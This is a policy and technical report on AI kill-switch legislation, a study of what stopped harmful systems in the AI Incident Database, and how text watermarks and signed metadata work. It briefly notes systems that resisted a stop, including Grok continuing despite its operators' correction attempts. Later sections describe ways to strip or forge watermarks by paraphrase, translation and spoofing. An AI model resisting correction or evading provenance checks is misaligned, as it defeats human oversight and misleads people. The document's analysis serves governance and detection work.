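Critics fear that a kill switch would be more dangerous than the AI it is meant to stop, as the title of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) suggests. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on a few models, anyone who can trigger a shutdown can do serious damage without breaking into any of those institutions. Perez warns that giving more people the authority to stop a system gives an attacker more people to impersonate. He wants the recipient of a stop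 command to use equipment that the AI agent cannot touch to verify who sent the command and whether the sender may require that particular step.

This objection is stronger against some designs than others. Under the bill, the Secretary would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out with controls that mostly exist already. An attacker would still have to fool the staff or break into the company. ControlAI hopes a regulator could quickly "pull the plug" on several companies. That is riskier, because direct access to all their systems would let one break-in shut down many services. Relying on staff to carry out the order is slower but safer, and the bill's drafters seem to have accepted the delay.

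Other critics doubt that lawmakers have thought through what they are creating. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The bill does name the official who can order a shutdown, but Perez finds gaps on the other two points. An order can reach the company that operates the system, but not the cloud companies and network services that other parts of an agent may depend on. The Secretary must wait for an incident, even if serious harm is imminent. An order also has no expiry date and no conditions for restarting, although Anthropic and the government spent most of June negotiating a restart.

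A shutdown power could also be abused for political ends. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The bill offers some protection through its report to Congress and its route to court, but the Secretary who issues the order also hears the first challenge to it. Covered companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as a risk for breaking the law or even the company's own terms of service, grounds much broader than preventing catastrophe.

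In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) observed that without a federal framework, AI remains subject to state laws and to statutes Congress wrote for other purposes.

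### What stopped harmful systems in practice

If stopping is an institutional practice, institutions should have done most of the stopping in past cases of harm. Perez checked this against the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified about 1,400 incidents. Perez settled their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed in advance, and decided some of the hard cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

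In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop came from one of five places:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

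Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Automatic cut-offs, which come closest to a kill switch in the strict sense, were the rarest kind of stop. But the database probably undercounts them, because a cut-off that works quietly seldom makes the news.

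Perez also considered what could have stopped the 972 systems that carried on. In 340 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something it required was missing, which he classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Researchers documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. A Tesla on Autopilot illustrates a technical gap. In 2016 its cameras failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, a fault that legal authority could not have corrected.

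Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element varied with the kind of harm. It was a legal one in 92 per cent of cases of economic harm and 83 per cent of cases of informational harm, but in only 20 per cent of cases of physical harm. For systems that acted on their own over several steps, the missing element was a legal one in 14 per cent of cases.

The study's findings therefore support those who think governance needs law in cases of fraud and biased scoring, but they support the engineers on robots and agents, since a legal power to stop a machine achieves nothing if nobody can stop it. There is very little evidence on software agents, the systems that most worry supporters of the kill switch bill. Of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. Perez found just two systems that resisted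 a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

The 80 per cent figure also needs care. The database collects things that went wrong, so it misses many harms that somebody prevented, and it over-represents recent and highly visible incidents. What counts as a "stop" is also hard to follow. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts as one, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one running into a child does not, because the harm was already complete.

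The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Two models can also make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they agreed, he changed 5.

The split between legal and technical gaps is the least reliable result because it depends heavily on one rule. Under that rule, deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms count as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80 per cent to about 41 per cent. That assumption is extreme but has some basis, since Perez accepts that nobody can yet screen such content reliably before it spreads. The contrast between informational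 and physical harm is more believable than the overall total.

### Seven binding provisions

Perez then looked for the missing legal authority in forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop one. This proportion is less striking given that the forty include voluntary standards and thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots. The seven also differ widely in what they allow.

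| Instrument | Who can act | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The business using a high-risk system must suspend its use; public authorities can take a system or model off the market | The business has reason to think the system presents a risk; authorities act under separate rules |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output |
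| China's Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | The provider must stop illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | Regulators act if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | The provider must limit or stop the service; regulators can order it to stop | The provider discovers a major security threat, or refuses to make corrections |
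| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | People face imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister can order an operator to end a violation | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI (2025) | Developers and providers must suspend or recall the system where necessary; state agencies can require it | A serious incident occurs |

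South Korea's older law comes closest to a public kill switch, but because any of the central agencies can use it, none has a particular duty to be ready. Vietnam divides the responsibilities most completely. Both countries have an existing law that goes further than any AI-specific law the United States has enacted.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a kill switch. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, although stopping an agent mid-task may itself cause problems. The Act gives no public authority the power to press the button or order someone else to press it. Authorities can withdraw or recall a risky system, and the European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a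 general-purpose model, but these powers only control what is available on the market.

The duty to provide the stop button can also fall on a company that is less able than the original developer to stop the system. A business that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but it then owes the new provider only information and help, mainly to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

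Under nearly all of these instruments, the evidence for a stop comes from the company that would have to stop. A hospital in Europe must suspend a high-risk diagnostic system if it has reason to think the system is risky, but it cannot inspect the model and must monitor it using the provider's instructions. Perez proposes that businesses using AI report serious incidents to the regulator and the provider at the same time, and that the regulator be required to respond to credible reports with a reasoned decision by a deadline. He also wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and contest a developer's findings. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with an employee's level of access and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do this, but the arrangement depends on their promises and contracts, not on a law.

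Regulators with general powers can sometimes order more than a pause. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had developed with its users' biometric data. A later order barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and required it to delete the algorithms it had built from customers' images. In both cases the Commission relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had carried out the deletion. Although the Commission could order deletion, it had no technical means of confirming that every copy was gone. Perez points out that further training can make a copied model hard to recognise.

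## How reliably watermarks and signed metadata identify AI content

A shutdown stops a model from producing more content, but the text, pictures and recordings it has already produced remain in circulation. Watermarks and signed metadata travel with that output, so someone who finds a fraudulent letter or a faked photograph may be able to trace it. This helps with one of the six tasks, detecting a breach. Their value depends on how often they survive and how often the detector is wrong, and both vary a great deal with the material.

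### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The committee was", for example, "pleased" might have a probability of 30 per cent and "happy" 20 per cent, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. Several tokens would often do equally well, and a watermark makes use of that freedom:

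1. The provider chooses a secret key, which is a long number.
2. Before each draw, the software combines the key with the last few tokens to produce a seed, a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The seed splits the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest.
4. The software tilts the draw towards the favoured tokens.
5. Later, a detector with the same key goes through a suspect text, works out which tokens were favoured at each position, and counts how many of them appear.

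The detector does not need the model. The seed changes with the preceding words, so "pleased" may be a favoured token in one sentence and not in the next. A reader therefore cannot spot the watermark by looking for particular words.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, called the favoured tokens green. Someone writing without the key will use green tokens only as often as chance allows. The detector therefore compares the count with chance, using a standard statistical test that later schemes, such as the one in *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), have adapted:

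z = (g − pT) / √(p(1 − p)T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of those tokens that are green, and p is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Chance alone would produce about pT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which is how far the count typically departs from pT by chance.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 124, the z-score is 24 divided by 7.1, or about 3.4. About one in 2,900 unwatermarked passages would score that high.

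Whether 124 green tokens are enough to count the passage as watermarked depends on how often the tester is willing to flag unmarked text by mistake. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives the example of flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which produces a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The passage would need 129 green tokens to be flagged at that threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would need only 117.

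The formula also slightly understates the test's false-positive rate. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this happens because the formula only approximates the distribution of green tokens. In the worked example, an exact calculation puts the odds of a false positive at about 1 in 2,400. The gap is small here, but it matters more when a detector checks millions of texts.

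### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024 with a different scheme, SynthID-Text, and Anthropic has since based Claude's watermark on it. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. A small version has three rounds:

1. The software computes a seed from the secret key and the previous four tokens.
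2. It draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities. A likely token may appear several times.
3. It uses the seed to give each candidate three scores, each of them 0 or 1.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. The second score decides the next round and the third score decides the final. The winner becomes the next token of the text.

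Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their tests. A literal tournament of that length would start with more than a billion candidates, so the software needs a mathematical shortcut. The detector checks a text by recomputing the scores of the text's tokens and averaging them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

The strength of the watermark depends on how freely the model could choose each token. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the formula for a single round. The winning token has a score of 1 with probability 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two draws produce the same token. If two words are equally likely, C is 1/2 and the probability rises to 62.5 per cent. If only one word is possible, C is 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent, as in unmarked text. A short story therefore carries a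 much stronger watermark than a telephone number.

The tournament also affects the writing differently from the green list. A green-list scheme raises the probability of green tokens, so the text is drawn from a slightly different distribution than the one the model computed. Raising that probability further makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text somewhat.

SynthID-Text can avoid that drawback if each match has exactly two candidates. Suppose the model gives "happy" a probability of 60 per cent and "glad" 40 per cent. Two draws both produce "glad" 16 per cent of the time, so it wins those matches automatically. They produce one of each 48 per cent of the time, and "glad" wins half of those matches because the scores are effectively random. Its total is therefore 16 plus 24, or 40 per cent, the same as before. The key influences the choice at any particular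 place in a text, but over many places "glad" appears as often as it would without the watermark. Engineers call such a scheme non-distortionary.

The watermark still makes repeated answers to the same question more alike when the key is fixed. Providers can compare more than two candidates in each match, which strengthens the mark but changes the model's output distribution and lowers quality somewhat.

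Google tested the non-distortionary version on live traffic by comparing about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01 and 0.02 per cent respectively, well within the range of chance. Google ran this test on its own product and published only the totals, but the result is believable because the tournament's arithmetic predicts it.

### What an independent test found

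Outsiders cannot repeat Google's comparison because no provider has released matching watermarked and unwatermarked answers from the same model. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) instead ran the public SynthID-Text software in its non-distortionary setting on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model produced three answers to each of 500 open-ended prompts. The first answer had a watermark, the second had no watermark but used the same random seed, and the third had no watermark and used a different seed. The difference between the two unwatermarked answers shows how much answers vary by chance, which is the baseline for judging the watermark's effect. The same comparison covered 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

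| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prose perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in prose perplexity with only a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Marked prose's win rate against unmarked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Marked code that passed its tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked code that passed its tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
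| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that marked prose outscores unmarked prose | 78% | 82% |
| Chance that marked code outscores unmarked code | 55% | 57% |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. The watermark had almost no effect on the perplexity of prose, and on Llama, changing the random seed affected perplexity more than the watermark did. When a language model was used to compare the answers in pairs, most comparisons ended in ties.

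The results for code were less clear. Gemma's pass rate didn't fall, but Llama's fell by 3.1 points. Nemecek and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to five points as equivalent, but the margin of error on Llama's result extends slightly past that limit, so the true drop could be slightly more than five points.

The detection results, all at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, are much weaker. The detector missed about three in five marked passages of 200 tokens, and more than two in five at 400. On code, it did little better than a coin toss, because programs tend to be short and the rules of a programming language leave little choice about the next token. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart. This should ease programmers' fears that a watermark will spoil their code,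 but it is a problem for regulators who want to trace it.

These figures describe the published method on two fairly small models, with English prompts. They do not measure Gemini, Claude or any other deployed system, whose settings remain secret. A provider may use a stronger watermark or a better detector. Nemecek and colleagues averaged the scores, whereas Google has also released a detector that learns from examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, avoids such a detector because its results depend on its training examples, and a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. Testing a deployed watermark without its key is hard. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried it on Claude, and the planned test was inconclusive.

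The chance that a flagged pupil cheated depends on how common cheating is, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a school checks 1,000 homework answers of 200 tokens each, and ten of them came from a watermarked model. At the rates Nemecek and colleagues measured, the detector would catch about four of the ten and wrongly flag about ten of the other 990, so most of the flagged pupils would be innocent. If half the answers had come from the model, the detector would flag about 195 correctly and about five wrongly.

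A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent pupils but miss more watermarked answers. The detector could also return "uncertain" for borderline scores, as Google's does. This is sensible, though it leaves many short texts without an answer.

### Editing and deliberate removal

People will edit most watermarked text before anyone checks it. In SynthID-Text, each score depends on a token and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil five scores. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that if an editor replaces one token in ten at random, 0.9⁵ of the scores, or about 59 per cent, remain intact. The detector cannot distinguish these from the spoiled ones, so it needs nearly three times as much text to reach the same confidence. An edited passage of 200 tokens then carries about as much evidence as 70 unedited tokens.

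Real editors tend to concentrate their changes in a few sentences, which leaves more of the watermark intact than calculated here. The calculation is still a good reason to doubt a confident verdict on a short text. The European Union's voluntary code of practice calls for watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but Delbianco and colleagues warn that text of about that length may be too short to judge after ordinary editing.

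Published studies broadly agree on which changes a text watermark can survive. According to Nemecek and colleagues, it largely survives light edits, weakens substantially when another model paraphrases the text, and does not survive translation. They also describe a tool posted on GitHub in August 2026 and advertised as removing Claude's watermark. It received more than ten thousand stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

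Better engineering can raise the limit but probably cannot abolish it. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that a strong watermark is impossible under certain assumptions. By "strong" they mean that an attacker with realistic computing power cannot remove the mark without noticeably damaging the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. The theorem makes two assumptions about the attacker:

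- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a changed output answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- The attacker can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of such changes can reach the whole range of good answers.

If both assumptions hold, then for any watermark there is an efficient attacker who can turn a marked output into one that is at least as good and almost certainly unmarked. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

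A detector with a low false-positive rate must treat nearly all the possible good answers to a prompt as unmarked. An attacker who can move freely among good answers will therefore almost certainly end up with an unmarked one. The attacker can't do this when a question has only one correct answer, but a watermark can't be embedded there either, because watermarking requires a choice among answers.

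The theorem also doesn't require the attacker's new text to mean the same as the old one, which makes the attacker's task easier than one might expect. A cheating pupil, for example, can use any essay that would earn the same grade. Someone forging a letter from a particular person, with particular facts in it, can change less of the text, so the theorem gives less assurance that the attack will work.

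Some watermarks may still be useful, and removing them may take more than a little effort. In their plain-language summary, *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) point out that a weak watermark can help developers keep AI-generated text out of their training data. It can also catch people, possibly a great many, who copy and paste without thinking about detection. But they expect a determined attacker to win, and they expect the attacker's advantage to grow because better models make both assumptions easier to satisfy.

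Researchers disagree about how hard watermarks are to remove in practice. Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks with only a slight loss of quality. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested the theorem's two assumptions and found both doubtful. Even after hundreds of changes, other models could always tell which of two original texts an altered one had come from, so the changes had fallen far short of covering the full range of good answers. The best automatic judge of quality matched human opinion only about 77 per cent of the time. Attacks removed the watermark in 26 per cent of cases on average, but in only about 10 per cent when counting just the texts that people judged to be as good as the originals.

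Harel-Canada and colleagues show that attackers with the tools of early 2025 often failed to meet the theorem's assumptions. This does not refute the theorem, whose conclusion is conditional on those assumptions. Those tools are now old, and the experiments covered one general kind of attack, which its inventors never presented as the most efficient. A 10 per cent success rate would discourage a pupil submitting one essay, but it may be enough for someone sending thousands of fraudulent messages.

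A fraudster may not need to remove a watermark if they can generate text without one. SynthID-Text adds its watermark as the software draws each token, and people who run an open-weight model on their own machines control that software. Dathathri and colleagues accept that enforcing a watermark on such copies is difficult. A watermark built into the weights would be in every copy, and Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, recommends more research on that approach. But he compared the existing methods and found that none met all four of the EU's criteria of reliability, interoperability, effectiveness and robustness.

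Even when a provider fully controls its servers, its text is watermarked only if it chooses to add a watermark. Google introduced one for Gemini before any European duty applied. OpenAI built a text watermark but chose not to release it, and explained why in 2024. Text watermarks therefore do little to detect a breach by an unwilling party, which they would have to do to replace law in the strong sense. They are much better at identifying text from people who have no particular reason to hide its source.

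### Forged and misleading marks

Attackers can also imitate a provider's watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list this attack, called spoofing, among the known weaknesses of schemes like theirs. Souverain gives the example of an attacker who spreads antisemitic text and makes it look as if a particular company's model wrote it.

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of pictures, sound and video, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) use the term "reversal attack" for making genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. This may do more harm than removing a mark, because a false mark gives people a reason to believe something untrue, while a missing one leaves them uncertain.

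A watermark can mislead even when nobody is cheating. If a job applicant writes a letter and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, the corrected letter may carry the chatbot's watermark. A detector would correctly identify the text as the model's output, but an employer would be wrong to conclude that the applicant had written none of it. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for text that mixes human and AI writing, although it must be among the most common kinds that people check with a detector.

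### Pictures and sound

Young and colleagues concentrate on images, audio and video because marking is more mature there than for text, where they expect high error rates in many situations. Watermarking software changes the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a decoder can recover the hidden signal. The signal often contains an identification number that can lead to a fuller record kept elsewhere. Engineers can make a watermark robust, so that it survives certain kinds of processing, or deliberately fragile, so that even mild changes to the file break it. Some material, such as pictures in pure black and white, still lacks reliable techniques.

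Ordinary processing is a much easier test for a watermark than editing with another AI model. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) examines editing with diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, and recommends using it as a stress test for any hidden signal. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which moderately well-equipped attackers pushed detection below 50 per cent for three leading families of image watermark. Those attackers were trying to destroy the mark, so the results are little guide to whether it survives when somebody merely crops and posts a picture.

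For audio, Young and colleagues recommend the same combination as for pictures, an inaudible watermark and a signed record of where the file came from. They think neither is enough alone. Sound recorded offline on an ordinary device is a particular problem, because the owner may be able to tamper with the record before the device signs it. Young and colleagues conclude that such recordings will not give high-confidence results until manufacturers build secure hardware into the devices.

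### How signed metadata works

A watermark hides in the content, whereas signed metadata sits beside it in the file. The C2PA standard takes its name from its publisher, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and image generators now attach such records to their output. The process has four steps:

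1. The camera, editing program or AI system writes a manifest, a record of what made the file, how it has changed, and whether AI was involved.
2. It computes a hash, a short value that depends on the file's data, and puts the hash in the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate links the key to the company or device that holds it.
4. Anyone who receives the file can use checking software to recompute the hash and confirm that the certificate comes from a trusted authority.

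The signature check fails if someone changes the protected data or rewrites the manifest, and forging a valid signature without the key is practically impossible. The check has a great advantage over a watermark because there is no score to interpret or threshold to dispute. Signed metadata also suits a news agency that wants to prove a picture is its own, since the agency has a strong incentive to keep the record intact.

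The manifest is easy to lose, though, often by accident. A screenshot leaves it out because it saves only what is on the screen. When a social network compresses a photograph to save space, it creates a new file, usually without the manifest. Copying the manifest into the new file would not be enough, because the hash of the original would no longer match the compressed data. The network would have to create and sign a new manifest that linked the two versions. The problem is worse for plain text, which has nowhere to keep a manifest once someone copies it out of a document.

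A manifest that survives offers only limited proof. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, notes that C2PA makes only two security claims, which are that checking software can detect tampering with the credentials and that it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. The second claim does not cover data in an "exclusion range", which the hash leaves out. The critique also faults advocates for sometimes overselling the system to the public, although its designers never meant it to determine whether content is authentic.

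*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a signed record cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene was real. A photographer could stage a riot with actors and still produce a valid signed record. Young and colleagues, whose employer helped to found C2PA, make the same point. A valid record identifies the signer, but people must still decide whether to trust that signer.

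Combining watermarks and manifests makes sense because they fail in different ways. Young and colleagues propose that a watermark carry an identification number that links to a stored copy of the manifest. If a screenshot strips the manifest from a picture, a checker can read the number from the watermark and find the stored copy. This works only if the watermark survives and somebody maintains the store. After an edit, the watermark and the manifest may also contradict each other, which can confuse the public but gives an investigator a specific discrepancy to look into.

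### What a missing mark means

People will often find neither a watermark nor signed metadata. Even text from a watermarked model may be too short, too predictable or too heavily edited to carry a clear watermark. A picture may have lost its metadata when someone posted it on a social network.

The measurements by Nemecek and colleagues allow a rough calculation for text. If a reader initially thinks there is an even chance that a 200-token passage came from a particular marked model, finding the mark raises that chance to about 97 per cent. Finding no mark lowers it only to about 38 per cent, because the detector misses many marked passages of that length. Neither result is much evidence about whether some other model wrote the passage.

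The lack of a signed record is also no evidence that someone faked a picture or video. A bystander who films a police officer hitting someone may have an old phone that doesn't sign videos, and even if a newer phone does, a messaging app may strip the record. Young and colleagues worry that as signed pictures become more common, people will discredit authentic ones that have no record. An officer who wanted to dismiss the bystander's video could point to its missing record.

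## Who checks a watermark and settles disputes about it

Anyone accused because of a watermark needs somebody who can test the detector and, if necessary, overrule its result. European law now requires companies to mark AI output and make the marks detectable, but it leaves most of the testing to the companies themselves.

### What Article 50 requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificially generated or altered. The duty does not cover standard editing that does not substantially change the user's material, or certain uses that the law authorises for investigating crime.

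A provider's methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. In deciding what is feasible, a provider may consider the cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply.

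The Act does not define the four criteria. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, point out that a provider cannot tell from the Act alone how much processing a mark must survive, or what reliability means for a system that gives different answers to the same question. They also find it unclear who decides what is feasible, and by what standard. Delbianco and colleagues suggest evidence that a provider could produce for each criterion:

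| Criterion | Evidence | What the evidence would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | How much output carries the mark, how long a text must be, and how often the detector finds the mark or cannot decide | That every text carries a mark, including exempt or shortened ones |
| Interoperable | A documented way for others to find and use the detector | That different providers' scores mean the same thing |
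| Robust | Detection rates after named kinds of editing and attack | That the mark survives every attack |
| Reliable | Error rates for stated kinds of text, with signed results | That the result for one disputed text is right |

The last row matters most to an accused person, because a detector with an excellent record can still be wrong about their text.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in some of the detail. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply, while other companies must persuade the authorities that their own methods are adequate. The authorities can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

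About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. Only 103 had signed the section for providers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The others had signed only the section for organisations that use generative AI, such as publishers and advertising agencies. Midjourney and DeepSeek were not on the list, though Article 50 also binds them if people use their systems' output in the EU.

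The Code asks providers to combine signed metadata with a watermark wherever they can. A watermark alone is enough for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata reliably. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, signatories must also offer a means of detection, usually for free. People must be able to download the detection result with a digital signature, and providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027.

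For now, providers mostly test their own work. Garina notes that common benchmarks do not yet exist, so companies will begin with internal methods. There is also no agreed measure of "effective". In PLMJ's reading of the Code, effectiveness depends on whether people can get a detection result and understand it, with no numerical target. Delbianco and colleagues would also want to know how often the detector succeeds.

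The Code also lets a provider restrict its text detector to verified experts while the results are unreliable enough to mislead people. This precaution is reasonable because detectors miss many short passages. But Delbianco and colleagues note that it creates an awkward incentive, since a provider with a poor detector may keep it from the public and also decides how much to spend on improving it.

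### Labelling rules in China and California

China requires online platforms to do much of the checking under its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add a visible or audible label to output that could confuse the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. When somebody posts a file, the platform must look for the hidden label and tell viewers if it finds one. If it finds no label but detects other signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. This warning could therefore appear on a genuine photograph that looks artificial.

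California's AI Transparency Act relies more on the public. It requires providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool that anyone can use. In 2025 the state legislature postponed the Act's start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect. A violation can cost $5,000 a day, but only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can sue for the penalty. Providers must collect users' comments on how well their tools work, but this does not give users a right to appeal against a result.

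California's law applies to images, video and audio, but not text. European rules cover text but let providers withhold the detector from most of the people whose writing it might be used to check.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic updated a help page on 10 August 2026 to explain how it would mark Claude's output, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Four days later, Anthropic published *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a longer explanation for worried users. New Claude models would watermark their text by default, and users could not switch this off. The duty to mark output is European, but Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. It had faced a similar problem in June, when it could not separate its users by nationality.

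Thousands of people joined the online discussion, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Nemecek and colleagues summarized the argument as four claims by users and five assurances by Anthropic, then asked who could test each one. They chose the positions to illustrate the debate and did not survey how many people held them.

| Subject | Users' claim | Anthropic's assurance | Who could settle it |
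|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The watermark makes the output worse, especially code | It has no practical effect on quality or content | Anyone can test the published method; testing Claude requires marked and unmarked output from Anthropic |
| Visibility | None of the four | Readers cannot notice it | The same |
| Hidden characters and extra tokens | None of the four | There are none | Anyone, using Claude itself |
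| Privacy | It secretly identifies users | It carries no identifying information | An auditor with access to Anthropic's keys |
| Removal | It is easy to remove and so useless; it is impossible to remove and so inescapable | It survives light editing but not a complete rewrite | Anyone can test the published method; testing Claude requires access to its detector |

Outsiders can fully test only one of Anthropic's assurances about Claude, the one about hidden characters and extra tokens, and users' inspections so far support it. This makes the other assurances slightly more credible, though a lie about hidden characters would have been easy to expose.

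Privacy questions are the hardest to settle. The published SynthID-Text method puts no information about the user into the text. But a provider could give each corporate customer a different key and trace a leaked memo to its source by checking which key matched. The memo would contain nothing extra, and no outside test could reveal the practice. Anthropic denies that its watermark or key can identify anyone. That may well be true, but Anthropic cannot prove it to outsiders without letting somebody examine how it manages its keys.

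Nemecek and colleagues treat the two claims about removal as a sign that the debate lacks shared evidence, since the same mark cannot be both easy and impossible to remove. That is a little unfair to the users, because different people may have made the claims with different situations in mind. A determined cheat can have another model rewrite an essay, while an honest employee who makes a few corrections may leave the watermark in place without knowing it.

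The watermark also fits poorly with the exemption for standard editing. Anthropic applies it at the level of the model, so it can appear in any words that Claude chooses, whatever the user asked for. If Claude only corrects a few commas, there may be too little for a detector to find. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so an article that a historian wrote herself will carry the watermark once Claude has translated it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported this limitation when the news broke, and Anthropic acknowledges it.

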